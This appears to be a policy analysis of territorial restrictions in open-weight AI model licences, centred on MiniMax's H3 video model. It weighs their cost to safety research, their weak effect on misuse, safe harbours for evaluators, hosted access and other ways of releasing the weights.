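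Suppose EU authors wrote 30% of the papers on text-only Llama models and 20% of those on image-reading ones, while the shares for Qwen were 30% and 28%. The estimated effect would be:

(20 − 30) − (28 − 30) = −8 percentage points

The drop of 2 points for Qwen reflects the general difference in interest, and the other 8 points would be the estimated effect of Meta's exclusion. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 960 papers on each of the four groups of models. There are probably too few safety papers for that, so the study might have to count all research. A drop of 20 points would need only about 140 papers per group.

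Researchers doing such a study would have to read each paper's methods, because a researcher in Vienna may have used a hosted service or had a co-author in Boston run the model. They would also be measuring the combined effect of two obstacles, since Meta both withheld the licence and blocked downloads from the EU. MiniMax published H3 under a restrictive licence but apparently without a download block, so a similar study of H3 could help separate the two effects. Researchers could also look for abandoned projects by surveying laboratories, asking first which models they had considered and dropped, and only then about licences.

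Until someone does this, the size of the loss is a matter of judgement. It is probably small for language models, because many strong ones have no territorial restriction, and researchers can often use findings about how fine-tuning affects one model to decide what to look for in another. It is probably larger for video models, because H3 was the leading open-weight video model at its release and many AI safety researchers work in the four markets its licence excludes.

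### Whether the restrictions reduce misuse

Losing some research might be worthwhile if the same clauses kept powerful models away from people who would misuse them. MiniMax's concern about losing control of the weights is reasonable, since AISI's protein study suggests that even a safeguard built into the training data may not last.

A licence can plausibly reduce misuse by deterring businesses. Many people who want to make harmful videos lack the hardware or skill to run H3, and depend on someone else to host an altered version on a website. A company that hosted one in an excluded territory would face an additional legal risk. There is some evidence that people in this trade pay attention to licences. In the discussion under MiniMax's Q&A, the creator of an "uncensored" version of another video model asked whether they would be allowed to fine-tune H3 in the same way and host the result,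 with filters for illegal content.

A licence doesn't remove copies from circulation, and H3's files are on several sites that MiniMax does not control. Someone who wants a fake video of a company director for a fraud already intends to commit a crime and works in private, so clause V.4 is unlikely to deter them. Safety researchers publish the model's name, their methods and their results under their own names, usually with their employer's name as well. They are much easier to identify and have more to lose, so the clause probably deters research more than serious misuse. Nobody has measured either effect, so this is an inference from who has reason to comply.

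The list of excluded territories also poorly reflects where H3 could cause harm. Someone in a permitted country can use H3 to make a video imitating a person in London, and the video can reach London within seconds. H3's licence already bans harmful uses everywhere, which addresses misuse more directly than excluding four markets. If MiniMax wanted fewer copies in circulation, it would have to withhold the weights or check who downloads them, which would also affect people who ignore licences.

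### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Most proposals to protect researchers address a different problem, the risk of being sued or losing an account for testing closed models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing faults (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing standard flaw reports and a way to share them with every developer whose models might be affected.

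*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to the risks each creates, but it too covers only closed models. With Hunyuan and H3, researchers can already get the weights and lack only permission to use them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models contains a version of the safe harbour. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not putting public safety at risk. The promise covers models with systemic risk, so it would not help with smaller ones, and it binds only signatories. Meta had not signed by May 2026, according to Christoph.

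American law offers researchers less protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The developer's terms are usually the obstacle for open-weight models too.

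A promise not to sue over circumvented safeguards would help a researcher in Singapore, who already has a licence for Hunyuan, but it would not be enough for one in London, who has no right to run the model. A safe harbour for restricted models would therefore have to give researchers in the excluded territory the right to copy, run and fine-tune the model for non-commercial safety work, test its safeguards, and publish whatever outputs they need to report a fault. It could still forbid them to distribute a version with the safeguards removed.

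Tencent would have a legal reason to hesitate over an exception for European researchers, because it might weaken the exclusion that keeps the company from becoming Hunyuan's provider in the EU. The Commission could remove this objection by stating in its guidelines that permitting non-commercial safety research does not count as placing a model on the market.

MiniMax would risk less by permitting research in the EU, where it is already H3's provider. In the United States, it might fear that the studios would cite any new permission against it, though a licence limited to non-commercial research would give them little to cite. MiniMax could adapt the clause for researchers already in the M2.7 licence.

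## Hosted access and separate authorisation as substitutes

MiniMax lets people in the four excluded markets pay to use H3 on its servers or apply for a licence to run the weights themselves. The hosted service suits someone who wants finished clips, but not someone who needs privacy, a fixed version or a model they can retrain. A separate licence could meet those needs, but MiniMax has given conflicting accounts of how it decides on applications.

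### MiniMax's argument for hosting

MiniMax is more worried about losing control over compliance once the weights leave its servers than about H3 itself. When it hosts the model, MiniMax can enforce content controls, copyright measures, protections against misuse involving minors, and compliance with local law. Someone who runs the weights at home can do so without any of these.

Much of this is right. A host receives every request and can check every video before the customer sees it, so it can refuse to sexualise a photograph of a child and close the account. It can also adapt quickly to new laws. If South Korea required a new label on generated videos, MiniMax could add it to everything its service sent there, but not to videos that people made on their own computers. This is a sensible reason to treat weights more cautiously where the rules are still changing.

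But a host can't detect every misuse. MiniMax might recognise a famous actor in an uploaded photograph, but it usually can't tell whether an unknown woman agreed to appear in a video. It also doesn't see what customers do with a clip afterwards, such as posting a harmless-looking crowd scene as footage of a riot that never happened. Filters also fail or go unused, and hosting has not kept MiniMax out of court. The Hollywood studios are suing it over videos from its hosted service.

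The weakest step in the argument is from the loss of control to the exclusion of four markets. MiniMax has no more control over a copy in Tokyo than over one in London, and anyone in London can still download the file. Loss of control is a reason to withhold the weights everywhere, or to check who receives them.

Publishing the weights also makes the hosted service's filters less effective, because a customer whom the service refuses can try again on a local copy. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an essay in favour of open models, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. For H3, MiniMax's filters mostly control who can use the capability easily. This is still somewhat useful, since many people who would misuse a website won't install a video model.

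### What customers of the hosted service gain

The hosted service is much easier to start using. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to it, estimates about two minutes to a first clip. Running H3 locally requires a 42.5-gigabyte download, a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory and an evening of work if all goes well. Atlas Cloud charges $0.14 per second of video, or $0.70 for a five-second clip, and recommends hosting to anyone who makes fewer than about 100 clips a month.

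At that rate, 100 clips cost $70, but discarded takes raise the total. A director who makes a ten-minute film and keeps one take in ten pays for 6,000 seconds of video, or $840. On a local copy, the discarded takes use only time and electricity.

Hosting also avoids the territorial restriction. A customer in Berlin uses the service under the service's terms, so clause V.4 of the weights licence does not stop them from showing the clips there. According to Atlas Cloud, the service has no revenue ceiling and does not require customers to display H3's name.

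The service's terms also include a promise to defend customers who meet five conditions against patent and copyright claims. The weights licence instead requires users to cover claims against MiniMax. The promise could help a studio that fears a copyright suit, but it excludes claims over trademarks and people's likenesses. Famous cartoon characters are often trademarks too, and likeness is one of the areas of law that MiniMax describes as unsettled.

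### What they lose

Hosted customers send their prompts, pictures and footage to another company and rely on its promise about how it will handle them. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Germany's data protection authority found in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app unlawfully transferred users' data to China. The authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. No regulator appears to have made a similar finding about MiniMax.

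The Atlantic Council points out that a model running on the user's own hardware sends no data elsewhere. This is true of the weights, but the software that runs them may connect to the internet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists regulated work and the analysis of sensitive data among the important professional uses of open models. For example, a hospital that wanted to make training videos from recordings of patients might have no acceptable hosted option.

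The service can also change. MiniMax promises to keep the H3 service available worldwide and to announce licence changes openly, but it does not promise to keep the same version of the model running. A studio halfway through an animated series could find that its main character looks different after an update, with no way to return to the old version.

A government can end hosted access as well. Fortune (2026) reported that after the American export order of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no access to Fable 5 until the end of the month.

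Atlas Cloud says customers cannot fine-tune H3 or add adapters through the hosted service. This restriction is partly a choice, because a host could train an adapter on a customer's footage and run it on its own servers. The customer would still depend on the host's data rules and could not examine or alter the base weights. Comfy's cloud service comes closer to local use because its $35-a-month plan lets customers import their own models, though Comfy does not specify whether this includes adapters for H3.

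### The components MiniMax kept

Someone with permission to run the weights may still need the hosted service, because the public download lacks the high-resolution module and the component that prepares prompts. Comfy's Professional licence, which covers up to ten users, apparently provides neither, because it applies only to the distilled, open-weight versions.

Comfy says the Enterprise licence includes "every model version, undistilled weights included". That might include the high-resolution module, but Comfy names only the undistilled weights and doesn't mention the prompt component. A studio that wants to bring the whole product in-house would have to ask for the module and the prompt component before signing.

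Comfy's advertising makes this harder to work out. In its August announcement, Comfy praised 2K video running locally on an inexpensive graphics card. According to Atlas Cloud's comparison, local copies have a native resolution of 768 pixels on the short side and reach 2K only after a second pass that regenerates the video. Both descriptions can be true, but the hosted service produces 2K directly.

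### Applying to MiniMax

MiniMax's Q&A describes the application process in two ways. In one passage, MiniMax promises to review how the applicant plans to use H3 and confirm that suitable safeguards are in place, and says it "may authorize" the use after that. In another, it promises licences to applicants who commit to safeguards that meet local legal standards. The first description implies an inspection and leaves MiniMax free to refuse, while under the second an applicant could qualify just by signing a commitment.

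MiniMax's representative, ryanlee-dev, replied that applicants would "auto get access", which fits neither description. The reply may have been hasty, but if it was accurate, MiniMax was not reviewing applicants' safeguards before approval.

The form's mandatory company field made it a poor fit for individuals. In the public discussion, a hobbyist asked what to enter in that field, and another user asked how MiniMax would verify that licensees weren't misusing the model. Neither question was answered there. Verification would be difficult in any case, because an applicant could demonstrate a filter to MiniMax and remove it later.

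The form was on Feishu, workplace software from the Chinese company ByteDance. ryanlee-dev wrote in August that the form would move to a MiniMax address "very soon". There appears to be no later public notice of a new procedure, the number of applicants or the terms they received. The Feishu form is therefore the only published way to apply to MiniMax directly. An applicant would be wise to get written permission that specifies the country, who may use the weights and whether they may show the outputs there.

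Even automatic approval would benefit both sides. MiniMax would get a promise it could enforce as a contract, which it may not have from someone who downloads H3 without applying, and the applicant would get legal certainty.

### Whether Comfy's licences cover the excluded territories

Comfy's commercial licences, which went on sale at the end of August 2026, probably cover the excluded territories, but nothing public confirms this. Comfy's guide, last updated on 1 September, twice describes the licences as available globally. It also says buyers have the right to use, sell and ship everything they generate. That right would be of little use to a studio in Berlin that could not run the model or show its videos in Germany.

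However, neither the guide nor the August announcement mentions the exclusions or MiniMax's application form. "Available globally" could mean only that a French company may buy a licence for its work in Geneva. Whether the licence also covers use in the excluded territories depends on the agreement that buyers sign, which Comfy has not published. It would be awkward for MiniMax to accuse a German customer of infringement after its official reseller had sold them a "global" licence. Still, a buyer would be safer if the agreement named the country where the weights will run.

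Comfy's licences don't suit everyone who needs permission. Comfy publishes no prices, and its terms exclude companies that want to sell access to H3 through an API or a marketplace. The licences are also designed for commercial work. ComfyUI Wiki told non-commercial users that the weights remained free to run, which is true in Tokyo but not in Seoul. A university in London that wants to test H3 would therefore have to buy a commercial licence it doesn't need or use MiniMax's form.

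### Four other ways to release the weights

Developers could reduce the harm of a territorial exclusion, or avoid one, by releasing the weights differently.

A research exception would let people in an excluded territory run the model for non-commercial study. The nearest existing example is MiniMax's M2.7 licence, which allows free research but requires prior written authorisation for commercial use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB. The exception might not cover a company that tests H3 before putting it in a product, because this safety work, though useful, has a commercial purpose. A fraudster could also claim to be a researcher, but can already download H3 without doing so.

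A developer could instead give the weights only to people it has vetted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release as a middle path between open and closed models. Meta tried a version of this with its first LLaMA model, which leaked within about a week. Vetting is more secure when users never receive the file. Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The partners used the model through Anthropic's servers, so they could not leak the weights, but they could not retrain them either. It is too late for vetting to keep H3's weights private.

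An exclusion could also have an expiry date. No model licence appears to contain one, and MiniMax gave no date when a user asked for a realistic timeline, despite describing its exclusions as "not yet". The database company MariaDB set a precedent in software with its Business Source License, which restricts commercial use of each version but makes it open source after at most four years. A dated exclusion would let companies plan and force the developer to reconsider a clause it might otherwise forget. But the developer would have to commit to a date before knowing how the law will develop, and four years is far too long for a video model. An exclusion of six or twelve months, which the developer could extend once if it published its reasons, would be more useful.

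The last option is to release the model worldwide and forbid particular uses. MiniMax itself did this with MiniMax-Text-01, whose licence grants worldwide rights with limits on use. Its Music 3 licence adds duties to credit the model and maintain safeguards, and lets companies with less than $20 million in yearly revenue use the model commercially for free. A ban on harmful uses applies to fraudsters wherever they are, without restricting honest users because of where they live. However, it is no easier to enforce than a territorial clause, and the developer accepts the legal risk in every country.

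| Design | What it protects | What it costs | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research exception | Independent study in excluded territories | Disputes over what counts as non-commercial research | MiniMax M2.7, which has no exclusion |
| Release to vetted users | The developer's choice of who gets the model | Slow approval, and all control if the weights leak | First LLaMA (weights); Mythos 5 (hosted) |
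| Exclusion with an expiry date | Time for legal review, and users' ability to plan | A commitment before the law is clear | None for model weights; the Business Source License for software |
| Worldwide release with limits on use | Equal access for lawful users | Legal risk everywhere, and weak enforcement | MiniMax-Text-01 and Music 3 |

For H3, a research exception would disadvantage MiniMax the least. The weights are already public, so it would mainly help people who want to follow the licence. A worldwide release would help far more users, but MiniMax has a real reason to avoid giving Americans general permission while the studios' case continues. That reason does not apply to the other three markets.

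### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Ten days before MiniMax released H3, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had triggered the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI soon signed too, although both mainly sell hosted access. PPC Land counted 77 signatories.

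Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for local control. Organisations that have the weights can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and deploy it wherever their business requires. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders also need capable models they can study.

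H3's licence denies a company in Seoul the freedom that the letter's signatories praised. However, they discussed government restrictions, not private ones. Meta signed the letter although its own licence bars developers in the EU from using Llama 4.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign. In a separate statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with MiniMax's basic concern that open weights are hard to safeguard, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them. But he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same reasoning counts against H3's exclusions as a safety measure, since businesses are the users most likely to obey them.

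Amodei instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology, where an attack could be much faster than the defence. Testing would address dangers that a licence cannot, though it would not resolve MiniMax's questions about copyright and likeness. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells hosted access and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run models themselves.

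Other commentators disagree about how much safety hosting provides. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights. It is right about this, and MiniMax's case for hosting depends on it. But a hosted service can carry other risks, such as a breach that exposes every customer's data at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes seriously both the argument that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property and the argument that they remove any chance of keeping criminals out.

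By the autumn, the concern had shifted to whether Chinese developers would keep publishing weights at all. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China's October draft export controls, which exempt hosted access, would also simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude technology already in the public domain. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of models, although it was not doing so.

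*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, treated the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open weights. It discussed what the controls mean for countries that want to run AI independently. An earlier CNAS article, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), had argued that Beijing would find openness and security harder to reconcile as its models improved, because it could not control an open model once it had spread.

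American politicians have the opposite worry, that too many companies already run Chinese weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these weights are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies that depend on a Chinese hosted service are easier to identify, but they can lose the model overnight, while those that have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if China stops the next release. If the final Chinese rules keep the exemption for APIs, developers will have another reason to sell access abroad and keep their best weights in China.
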